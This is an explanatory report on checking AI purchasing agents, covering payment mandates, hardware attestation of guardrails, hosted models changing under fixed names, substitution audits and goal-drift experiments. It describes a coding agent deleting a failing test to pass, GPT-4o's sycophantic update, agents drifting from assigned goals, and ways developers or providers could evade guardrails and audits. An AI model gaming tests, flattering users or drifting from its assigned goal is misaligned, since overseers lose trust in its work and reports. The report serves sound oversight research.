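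That work started from early drafts. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2 added purchases with no human present only in version 0.2, which was released with the transfer and whose number marks it as a pre-release. Verifiable Intent was at version 0.1. The documentation for FARIGATE, a product that checks agent payments, says that Google's earlier version of AP2 used different mandates, called Intent, Cart and Payment. A company that buys an "AP2-compatible" product should therefore ask which version it supports. AP2 also relies on a selective disclosure format whose basic version is a published IETF specification, but the extension that links open and closed mandates is still one person's draft.

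There is little public evidence from pilots. AP2's sample agents use mock payment providers, so they show that the messages work together but not how the protocol handles real fraud or disputes. In March, Fourez said that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service "in the coming months". Adyen, Checkout.com, Fiserv and Worldpay praised the plan, but they sell payment services and stand to gain from it. The announcement gave no pilot results.

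By the autumn, the payments industry was still working on common standards for payments by agents. On 11 September, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported an effort to make the companies' separate protocols work together. A week later, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had to establish open standards. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents for comment. On 2 October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

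Both specifications therefore count as previews on the maturity scale. Developers can try them, but no standards body has approved either one. Demand is also uncertain. Mastercard reports that only one person in ten is willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

### Limits that are harder to state than a price

AP2 suggests that its method of authorisation could apply to other kinds of action, and some developers have already tried this. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates* describes software in which an operator signs a mandate containing a list of permitted tool calls, a spending cap for each task and an optional expiry date. The agent's proposed calls go into a second mandate, which the software rejects unless every call is on the operator's list. *SPEC Mandate v1* similarly links an agent's tool decisions to a signed user authorisation that others can verify offline.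 A September draft hosted by the IETF (2026) cites a deployment in which a person signs a spending ceiling and a list of the records an agent may access.

These designs work well where a job has limits that software can test. Suppose a company lets a customer-support agent refund up to $50 on orders from the past 30 days. The refund system can check both numbers, and a mandate could confine the agent to the records of the customer it is talking to. But most of the agent's work is conversation. No field in a mandate can express "do not promise a repair that the warranty excludes", and a customer who receives such a promise has no mandate to check it against. The refund system also belongs to the company that runs the agent, so its checks are an internal control, whereas in a purchase an outside seller and card company can each refuse the transaction.

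Coding is harder still. A mandate can restrict a coding agent to one repository and to tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. But if the company asks the agent to fix a bug, the agent could delete the failing test instead. The deletion would pass, as the gift cards did, because both the tool and the repository are permitted. The company could forbid all changes to test files, but then the agent couldn't write the new tests that many repairs need. To tell a useful edit from a harmful one, somebody has to read the change and compare it with the task's purpose.

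## Hardware evidence of running code in Proof-of-Guardrail

A signed mandate shows what the procurement manager authorised, but not which software was running when the agent placed the order. That evidence has to come from the computer itself, usually from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that runs code and signs a statement identifying it. Checking that statement from another computer is called remote attestation. Phones use TEEs to protect cryptographic keys and fingerprint checks, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

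Researchers at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California built a system that uses remote attestation for a narrow purpose, to prove that an agent's guardrail ran while keeping the rest of the agent private (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*). A guardrail is software that screens the agent's messages and tool calls. When a developer offers an agent online and claims that a guardrail checks every answer, users can't tell whether the developer has skipped the guardrail or set it up wrongly. The developer is unlikely to open the agent for inspection, because its prompt is a trade secret.

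### From measurement to signature

The system splits the software into a public part and a private part. The public part is a wrapper program that contains an open-source guardrail and its settings. The private part is the developer's agent, including its prompt. Both run in an enclave, the isolated area that the TEE creates. A single answer goes through five steps:

1. The developer starts the wrapper in the enclave, and the TEE records a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the wrapper.
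2. The wrapper loads the private agent. The TEE has already taken its measurement, so the agent has no effect on *m*.
3. A user sends an input *x*. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail and produces a response *r*.
4. The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and requests an attestation document. The TEE puts *m* and *d* into the document and signs it with a key that the developer cannot reach.
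5. The user checks that the signature traces back to the TEE's operator, that *m* matches the published guardrail program, and that *d* matches the question and answer on the screen.

The signature stops the developer from forging the document, the measurement from running a weakened guardrail in a genuine enclave, and the hash of input and response from attaching a genuine document to an answer that never passed through the guardrail. The user can rely on *d* only because *m* matches, since the public code shows how the wrapper computes *d*.

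In *RFC 9334*'s terms, the enclave is the attester, and the user is both the verifier and the relying party. The reference value comes from public source code, so a user who builds the program can compute *m* without asking the developer. This is an advantage over the registries and identity tokens, where the company or its supplier decides what counts as approved.

For their trial, Jin and colleagues ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in Nitro Enclaves, the TEE service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The enclave held a small Linux system, the guardrail and a local server. The server was the agent's only route to a language model, so every request had to pass through the guardrail. The model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave on its provider's computers.

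### Tests of detection, delay and cost

Proof-of-Guardrail simulated three kinds of tampering. It changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation document 100 times, and the response shown to the user 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should have. This is modest evidence, because any correct hash function and signature scheme would catch these changes. It shows that the parts were assembled properly. The paper did not test whether a hostile agent could break the wrapper from inside the enclave, a much harder attack to stop.

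Proof-of-Guardrail also reports timings for its system with two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Loki. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Loki picks out factual claims and checks them through web searches.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the response in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
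| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the response in the factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the attestation document took only another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The percentages are rough because individual times varied widely. In the safety test, for example, the enclave's response times averaged 2.83 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.66. A fact check that takes 20 seconds with the enclave would take 16 without it.

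The hourly price rose much more, from $0.0104 for a small ordinary server to $0.192, or 18.5 times as much. Over a month of continuous running, that is about $140 instead of $8. The main reason is that the enclave must hold the whole guardrail system in memory, which requires a larger machine. A company that already runs its agent on a large server would see a smaller increase. For the purchasing agent, $140 is 7% of the $2,000 it is allowed to spend each month, which is a lot to pay for evidence about one guardrail.

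### What the proof leaves out

A guardrail can run exactly as published and still make mistakes. On conversations from the ToxicChat dataset, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was in fact unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56. The 46% of unsafe content it missed could still carry a valid attestation. Loki did better, with F1 scores of 0.76 on false statements and 0.67 on true ones. A company could choose a more accurate guardrail, but the proof would look just as valid for an inaccurate one.

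A dishonest developer can also exploit the guardrail's source code, which users need in order to know what *m* should be. The developer can use the code to find wording that the guardrail fails to catch, then write a private prompt that steers the agent towards that wording. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof alongside misleading advice.

The private agent is a separate gap in the evidence because the wrapper loads it after the measurement. The developer could change its prompt every day without changing *m*, and could even reverse the agent's purpose, provided the guardrail accepted the results. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might also tamper with the wrapper or bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting it to prompts and other non-executable text.

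The measurement covers nothing outside the enclave. The public code specifies which services the wrapper calls, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine server, but not which model that server runs. A provider could change the model behind GPT-5.1's name and the user would see the same valid proof. The safety guardrail had the same weakness because the researchers reached Llama Guard 3 through an outside service, OpenRouter, so the attestation covered the code that requested a safety verdict but not the model that produced it.

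In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent answered no and offered an attestation. This demonstration provided weaker evidence than the main design because the signed hash covered only the response, not the question. A developer could therefore take a genuine proof of a short answer such as "Yes, that is safe" and present it as the reply to a different question.

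Users must also trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect its signing keys. Jin and colleagues argue that this doesn't add another party, because the developer already uses AWS for hosting. That argument is stronger for the developer than for the user, who may never have chosen AWS. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, treat trust in the provider as a matter of policy. They expect cloud customers to accept evidence that their provider has helped to verify, but end users to accept only evidence that traces directly to the chip maker.

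Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as a proof of safety, and they recommend that users demand proofs only for guardrails that have done well in research and adversarial testing. The system is still useful because a developer who claims to run a particular guardrail can no longer simply leave it out, and an honest developer can prove the claim without publishing the agent.

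### Signed models and attested audits

Some related tools deal with the model, which Proof-of-Guardrail leaves outside the enclave. In model signing, a publisher lists the hashes of a model's files and signs the list, so anyone who downloads the model can confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains free software for this. The framework by Spina and colleagues includes model signing for the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model).

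A signature on a file doesn't show that a server later loaded that file, so a company needs a TEE to show this. Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, which would take too long to hash every time a server starts. Spina and colleagues instead encrypt the weights with a method that detects, during decryption, whether they were altered, and recommend recording the resulting digest as evidence. This works for a company that runs its own copy of an open model, but it doesn't help with the purchasing agent, because the provider keeps the weights on its own computers and would have to run the attestation itself.

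Attestable audits, which Schnabl and colleagues proposed in 2025, go further by running safety benchmarks in TEEs and connecting a model with its test results. According to Jin and colleagues, a user can confirm that the model in a conversation is one that has passed the audit. The evidence therefore covers how the model performed as well as which files the server loaded. However, it describes performance only on the benchmark's questions, and a model that refuses dangerous requests in a test may still accept a harmless request outside its assigned task, such as ordering a cake.

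Jin and colleagues consider their approach more flexible because a developer can adopt a guardrail that others have already tested instead of repeating a full audit. An audit provides evidence about a model before anyone uses it, while Proof-of-Guardrail provides evidence about a single answer. A careful buyer would want both, but each is still a research prototype.

### Draft standards for agents and continuous checks

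Companies can already buy the hardware for this. AMD, Intel and Arm have TEE technologies for processors, Nvidia has one for the graphics chips that run AI models, and the large cloud companies offer confidential computing as a service. However, the market lacks an agreed way to describe an agent in the evidence.

IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (2025) is a published specification for signed claims about a device or a piece of software, but it defines no claims specific to AI. Messous tries to fill this gap with his list of claims for AI agents. His draft also lets one token contain others, so a token from the hardware platform can contain one from the agent's operator, which contains tokens from the owners of the models. If any token fails verification, the checker must reject the whole set unless its policy allows an exception. This arrangement would suit the purchasing agent,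 whose cloud host, owner and model provider each control a different part. However, this version of the draft has expired.

Other individual drafts deal with different parts of the problem. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) covered what an agent can do, but it has expired. *PTV Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) addresses a gap in common identity systems, which don't verify which model an agent runs or whether it follows its policies. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) sketches a way to tie signed records of an agent's actions to evidence from the hardware, which could let an auditor connect an order with the machine that placed it. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so none of these has the IETF's approval.

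Another difficulty is that a TEE usually measures software when it starts, but an agent may run for weeks. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, ed., 2026) says an agent should present fresh evidence of its current permissions, policies and enabled capabilities before a high-impact action such as a payment. A seller could then request new evidence with every order from a purchasing agent instead of relying on an earlier check. The document is a July draft for an IETF working group, which gives it more standing than an individual submission.

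Fresh evidence shortens the period in which a change can go undetected, but doesn't remove it. Someone could change the agent's settings between the check and the payment. Mihalcea notes that the working group knows of no current system that can guarantee later configuration changes will follow a policy the other party accepts.

The framework from Spina and colleagues sets out to replace the single check at start-up with continuous ones. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, released it for public review on 16 July with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary and the University of Kansas. It has three layers of evidence:

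- The platform layer checks that the TEE is genuine and its firmware is up to date.
- The image layer checks that the loaded software and configuration match an approved list.
- The runtime layer checks the running system, by default every 60 seconds.

If the platform or image check fails, or the runtime layer finds a serious violation, the company's security systems withdraw trust and can, for instance, revoke the keys that the agent needs to read data. Missing reports also count as failure, after a recommended limit of two reporting intervals (two minutes by default). The framework can also strengthen the SPIRE certificates that some companies issue to their agents. Spina and colleagues suggest issuing and renewing these certificates only while a machine passes attestation, though they do not accept SPIRE's own checks as hardware evidence.

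The runtime layer monitors a computer for unexpected programs, altered parts of the operating system and connections to unfamiliar addresses. This could reveal an intruder who has taken over the purchasing agent's server. It would not reveal drift such as the birthday cake orders, because ordering a cake and ordering paper from the same seller involve the same program and connection. Spina and colleagues place prompt injection outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. They allow outside monitoring services to report statistical drift in a model's outputs, but leave the format of those reports to a later revision and attestation between agents to future work.

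MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* invited comments on version 0.9.6 until 31 August 2026, with another revision to follow. Fr0ntierX and Invary sell related products, so they have a commercial interest in continuous attestation, though the framework endorses no particular product. The framework reports no trial results and leaves an open-source version that others could test to future work.

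| Tool | What it can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential-computing services | Which program an isolated machine loaded | Generally available product |
| OpenSSF model signing | Who published a model file, and that it is unaltered | Generally available open-source software |
| Entity Attestation Token | The format of signed claims, with none specific to AI | Standardised |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | That a named guardrail program ran before a response | Research prototype |
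| Attestable audits | That a model passed a stated test | Research prototype |
| IETF claims for AI agents | Which model and policies an agent has | Individual drafts |
| MITRE framework | That a machine and its software still match an approved state | Public review draft |

### A hash of the purchasing agent's prompt

Spina and colleagues propose one control that applies directly to the declared objective. When the system loads the files that hold an agent's system prompt, filter rules and safety policies, it hashes them and compares the hashes with approved values. Proof-of-Guardrail does not measure the prompt because that could expose the developer's secrets, but hashing the prompt would also protect them.

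Suppose the company runs the purchasing agent in an enclave and adopts this control. The procurement manager approves the prompt, and her team records its hash. If an engineer later changes $500 to $5,000 in the prompt and restarts the agent, the hashes differ and the image check fails before the agent places an order. Neither the agent's Entra credential nor Zhou's certificate for tools would detect this edit. The control could also help if the agent fetches its prompt from a database each morning, a case that SPIRE's container image check misses. The company would have to save the prompt as a file and rerun the check after each fetch, because the framework normally gathers this evidence only at start-up and when containers start or stop.

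A match establishes that the enclave loaded this text at a particular time. Several more things must happen before the agent obeys it:

- The agent's software must include the text in its requests to the model.
- The provider must pass the text to the model unchanged.
- The model must give it priority over everything else it reads, including hidden instructions on a seller's page.
- The model must understand "office supplies" as the manager does.

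An outsider can verify the first of these by inspecting the measured code. The other three happen on the provider's computers, which the company's attestation doesn't cover. The prompt's hash was the same in the sixth month of cake orders as in the first, and it would stay the same even if the provider changed the model.

The company can get stronger evidence by moving some limits from the prompt into the guardrail. A rule in the measured program that rejects every order above $500 works the same way each time, whatever the model's objective. The attestation would then show that the rule ran on this order. The seller probably wouldn't have the employee's original request, so the signed hash would cover only the order, as it covered only the response in the Telegram demonstration.

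The guardrail adds little to a payment mandate for enforcing the price limit, because the mandate already lets the credential provider refuse the order. It is more useful for restricting the agent to office supplies, a rule the mandate couldn't express. But ordinary code can't apply that rule to every product in a catalogue, so the guardrail would need a model to classify the goods, and that model would make mistakes. The seller could then receive valid proof that the classifier had examined an order, even if it had wrongly approved a cake as office supplies.

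## Hosted models that change under a fixed name

The company can hash the purchasing agent's prompt every morning and find no change even when the agent has changed, because it picks its rented model by name and the provider decides what that name refers to. The provider controls the model's weights, any hidden prompt it adds to the company's own, the filters that screen for misuse, and the software and chips that produce the answers. It can change any of these and keep the name. For the company, this is configuration drift in the one part of the agent that it can't inspect.

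Most such changes are routine maintenance. Others save the provider money, such as storing the weights at lower precision (quantization). A dishonest host could also charge for one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In six days, the name GPT-4o had covered at least three configurations: the old model, the new model, and the new model with an edited prompt.

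OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account added that several training changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. Results looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle".

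An agent that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API) may have been unaffected. According to a reply in the developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, the API name `gpt-4o` pointed to a dated snapshot from August 2024, while ChatGPT used a separate version. A company that had chosen `chatgpt-4o-latest` was at greater risk, because OpenAI documented that name as pointing to whichever version ChatGPT was using.

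A similar name, `chat-latest`, is still available. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that it pointed to a new model in June, August and October 2026, and recommends other models for production use. But those can change too. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the purchasing agent compared product photos, the fix might have improved its work, but the company's test results from before the fix would describe a system it could no longer use.

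### False claims and unbound claims

Suppose the company tests the agent in March with 100 requests for items other than office supplies, and the agent escalates every one to a person. In May an auditor repeats the test, and the agent buys 12 of the items. The March result may have been wrong, the auditor may have run the test differently, or both tests may have been sound and the model changed between them.

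Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, separate a claim that is false from one that nobody can still connect to a system. They call the second kind "unbound". In their notation, *i* is a name, *C* is the context in which people want to rely on the claim (such as a period or a region), and *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that the name leads to on occasion *c*. A claim is bound if there is one configuration *s* such that

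*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*

The March claim may be true of the March configuration but no longer be tied to the system in use in May. Correcting the March test would not fix this, because the company needs results for the system it is using now.

Regulators have the same difficulty. Ristea and Mavroudis note that, after reports in late 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

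### What 69,600 fingerprints show

As a partial remedy, OpenAI included a `system_fingerprint` field in each API response, meant to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt every time from one account, with the randomness setting at zero, so any variation should have come from OpenAI's side.

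| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six model names was stable enough to identify which system an evaluation had tested. Four of the names include dates, and researchers and auditors widely treat such names as fixed.

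The result is weaker as evidence that the models behaved differently. The study counted fingerprints but did not compare the answers that came with them. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field encodes, so a new value could mean new weights, or only that a different group of servers handled the request. The second explanation seems more likely for most of the 223 values, since OpenAI would hardly have retrained GPT-4.1 that often in two months.

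The fingerprints do carry some information about the model. `gpt-4o` shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, as expected if the name pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared none with any other name. An unfamiliar fingerprint is therefore little reason for concern, but one previously seen only with another snapshot would be worth investigating.

Different servers can also produce different text from the same weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to API services and to their own copies of two open models, with each model always choosing its most probable next word. The API outputs never matched the local ones exactly. A fingerprint cannot distinguish a harmless rewording of the purchasing agent's confirmation from a different choice of product.

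*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's official service with six other companies that host its model. All six gave measurably different answers from the official service, but the size of the difference had little detectable relation to accuracy on graduate-level science questions. The differences may matter more on longer agent tasks. On the host whose long outputs sometimes strayed furthest, the pass rate fell from 82.6% on the quarter of tasks with the least exposure to the model to 13.6% on the quarter with the most. However, long tasks may be harder anyway, and the gap between this host and its comparator did not widen steadily. Wu and colleagues treat the link as exploratory.

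According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer Responses API. OpenAI requires that API for tool calls with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, so a purchasing agent built on Astra would get no fingerprint.

### Testing a model's identity from its answers

Without help from the provider, a customer has only the model's output to work from. Asking the model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai and colleagues found that the answers usually identified a model's family and developer but not its size or precision, and that a hidden prompt could make a model identify itself as something else. Classifiers trained to recognise a model by its style did no better than chance at telling full-precision models from quantized ones.

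Statistical tests use more of the available information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and two models rarely assign the same probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares one API answer per prompt with many answers from a local copy of the model. The test scores each answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the API's score falls among the local scores. If the API runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among them. Scores that repeatedly fall near one end across prompts suggest a different model.

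The difficulty is that honest hosts run the same model with different settings. One may use a higher temperature (more randomness in the choice of words), and another may penalise repetition. A test that ignores this will accuse honest hosts, and one that allows for it may miss real substitutions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address the problem with an observation about batches of answers: an unusual setting shifts all of them a little, whereas a substitute model makes some of them very unusual. Their audit has five steps:

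1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the host and collects one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model over each answer. For every token, it computes the surprisal *s*, which is high when the model considered that token improbable.
3. It compares the total surprisal with what the model would expect of its own writing. With *H* as the expected surprisal and *σ*² as its variance at each token, the answer's score is *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*².
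4. It finds the one temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the shift caused by honest settings.
5. It counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the host if there are too many.

To set a limit on unusual answers, the auditor repeats the procedure on answers from its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. It takes the 95th percentile of the count for each configuration and uses the highest as the limit. For short answers from the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7, so an eighth unusual answer would flag the host.

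Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 ordinary hosts of Qwen3.8-27B and another open model, Gemma-4-31B-it. They then simulated cheating by mixing real answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed one. With a tenth of the answers replaced, the audit's power (its chance of catching the substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. All three failures involved the previous release of Qwen:

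| Model substituted for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling of a different design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

In the last case, substitution in long answers was almost undetectable, even when the substitute model generated a quarter of them and the auditor sent 400 requests. Statistical power never exceeded 0.07.

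The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 across the 26 hosts, and below 0.01 on 23 of them. Even the highest rate is acceptable for a single audit, but a company that audited the host with that rate monthly would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the audits were independent. It should therefore repeat a failed audit before accusing the host. Repeating one is practical because an audit cost less than $0.16 in recorded API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

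The audit can also detect some changes other than a swapped model. One host openly adds its own system prompt, and the audit flagged it in 79% of runs with short answers and 99% with long ones. The audit rarely detected heavy quantization from short answers, with at most 1.3% of runs flagging hosts that used four-bit weights.

Under the same conditions, the test from Zhu and colleagues and an older test, model equality testing, never detected a 10% substitution. The comparison is not neutral, because Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves and were proposing a rival method. Still, Cai and colleagues had already found that model equality testing did no better than chance when a quantized model wrote a fifth of the answers. API-TAIL is a research prototype, and only its developers have published results for it.

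### Model swaps and changes within one model

These tests work best when a host claims to run a published model but runs a different one. In the April 2025 episode, by contrast, the new version was still GPT-4o by OpenAI's own account. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a method designed to tell one company's model from another's usually averages out variation within each model, so it may miss this sort of change.

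Comparing a hosted model with its published version can reveal some changes. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on quantized and retrained versions of open models, and on models with a hidden prompt that weakened their safeguards. But the auditor needs a trustworthy copy of the original. API-TAIL, for instance, calculates its surprisal scores by running the claimed model's weights. If the purchasing agent uses a closed model, only the provider has a copy, so the company cannot calculate these scores.

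There are partial workarounds. Model equality testing needs only sample answers from the two services being compared, so a company that buys an OpenAI model through Amazon could compare it with OpenAI's own service. This might expose a change made by Amazon, but not one that OpenAI made in both places. Ventor-QTest also works without the model's weights, but it needs token probabilities from a trusted service, and OpenAI does not provide these for GPT-6 Astra.

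A closed model from a single provider can only be compared with its own past behavior. Wu and colleagues list three methods for detecting change over time. Log Probability Tracking uses the probability of a single output token, so it can't be used with Astra. B3IT uses only the output tokens produced by specially chosen inputs, and You've Changed compares linguistic features of the text. These methods can indicate that something has changed, but a buyer would still have to find out what changed and whether it affects the agent's work.

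A provider that recognises any of these tests can pass it more easily by sending the test prompts to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing one set of test prompts so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a second set private and changing it regularly. If the answers to the private set change while those to the public set don't, the provider may have adapted to the test.

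### Remedies open to a buyer

The easiest precaution is to pin the agent to a dated snapshot. OpenAI says that snapshots keep performance and behaviour "consistent", and a pinned agent should at least avoid planned replacements such as the one in April 2025. However, the fingerprint study gives reason to doubt that everything around the weights also stays fixed. The company should also keep using the same API. The forum post *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* reports substantial differences between two OpenAI APIs for the same model, though its authors suspect that only custom-trained models are affected. Pinning also works only until OpenAI retires the snapshot. On 1 October 2026 it gave notice that it would shut down `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` on 1 April 2027, which leaves customers six months to test a replacement.

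A contract can require the provider to give notice of other changes. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models whether "subtle" or not, but a contract gives a buyer more to rely on than a promise. A clause that covers only "material" changes would probably not have required notice of the April 2025 update, because OpenAI thought it was minor. A better clause would require notice of any change to a list of parts, such as weights, hidden prompts, filters and numerical precision. The buyer would still depend on the provider to report honestly, and notice of a change does not show how it affects office-supply orders.

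The company can measure that effect by running a fixed set of regression tasks on a schedule and after every notice. For the purchasing agent, these might include a $520 order, a request for a birthday cake, and a product page with planted instructions, each with a known correct response. This works on closed models and tests the behaviour the company cares about, but a small set can miss a change. If an update changes the agent's decision on 3% of orders, 50 representative tasks have a 22% chance of missing it, while 150 have about a 1% chance. Models also vary from run to run, so a single failure may be due to chance, and the company needs statistical tests on the agent's own traces to tell whether its behaviour has changed.

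Regression tasks can also miss problems nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's tests did with sycophancy. The company should store its tasks and past results somewhere it controls. OpenAI has made its evaluation service read-only and plans to close it on 30 November 2026.

Attestation by the provider, covering the model's weights and settings, would give the strongest evidence of which system answered. Cai and colleagues measured how much a trusted execution environment slows a small model running on a single GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3% and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. Those figures may not hold for a model that needs many GPUs, and Ristea and Mavroudis expect attestation at commercial scale to require a lot of engineering. A provider would also need to allow for harmless variation. If many of the 223 fingerprints for `gpt-4.1` reflect real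 differences in configuration, customers would need a list of approved measurements and some reason to believe that the configurations they represent all behave alike.

Until providers offer this, a company can narrow down the cause when a regression task fails. If the hashes of the purchasing agent's prompt and tools match the approved values, and its memory and the sellers' pages were the same in both runs, a repeated failure suggests that the provider changed something. The company can then ask the provider what changed, and have the manager approve each order until it gets an answer.

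## Experiments on goal drift without an attacker

The purchasing agent orders birthday cakes without an attacker misleading it. Researchers have produced this kind of drift in several ways, and each leaves different signs that a detector has to find in the trace, the ordered record of an agent's prompts, tool calls, results and answers in one run.

### Competing goals in a simulated fund

In the investment simulation by Arike and colleagues, the system prompt gave each agent one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. As the agent traded over several simulated quarters, it received news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured a competing goal. These contained arguments and complaints, but no instructions to change its goal. Once an agent began to drift, it also received articles praising the fund's strategy. The researchers call this "adversarial pressure", but much of it resembles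 ordinary office email. The purchasing agent would face something similar if staff kept writing that morale was low and a cake would help.

The drift score runs from 0 (no drift from the baseline run) to 1. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. A firmer prompt, with instructions to pursue only that goal and ignore the other, removed nearly all of this drift.

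It did not solve a harder test, in which the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing the temporary goal for only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. For this test, Arike and colleagues added a score for inaction, which is the fraction of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks minus that fraction in the baseline run. Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action, because they bought the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones.

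Suppose the procurement manager tells the purchasing agent to stock up before an office move and then return to normal. If the agent keeps buying at the higher rate, the extra orders appear in the trace as tool calls, but if it fails to cancel the extra standing orders, no tool call shows the failure. To reveal that failure, the trace would have to include a list of open orders at the end of each run and the condition that was supposed to end the stocking up.

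Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier behaviour, and that distance from the original instruction matters less. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

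The four models in the study, two versions each of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, date from 2024 and are now old. Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare future models because it was already too easy for the best of the four.

### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on models from 2025. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the inherited run included a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. The others mostly invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, so they again drifted through inaction.

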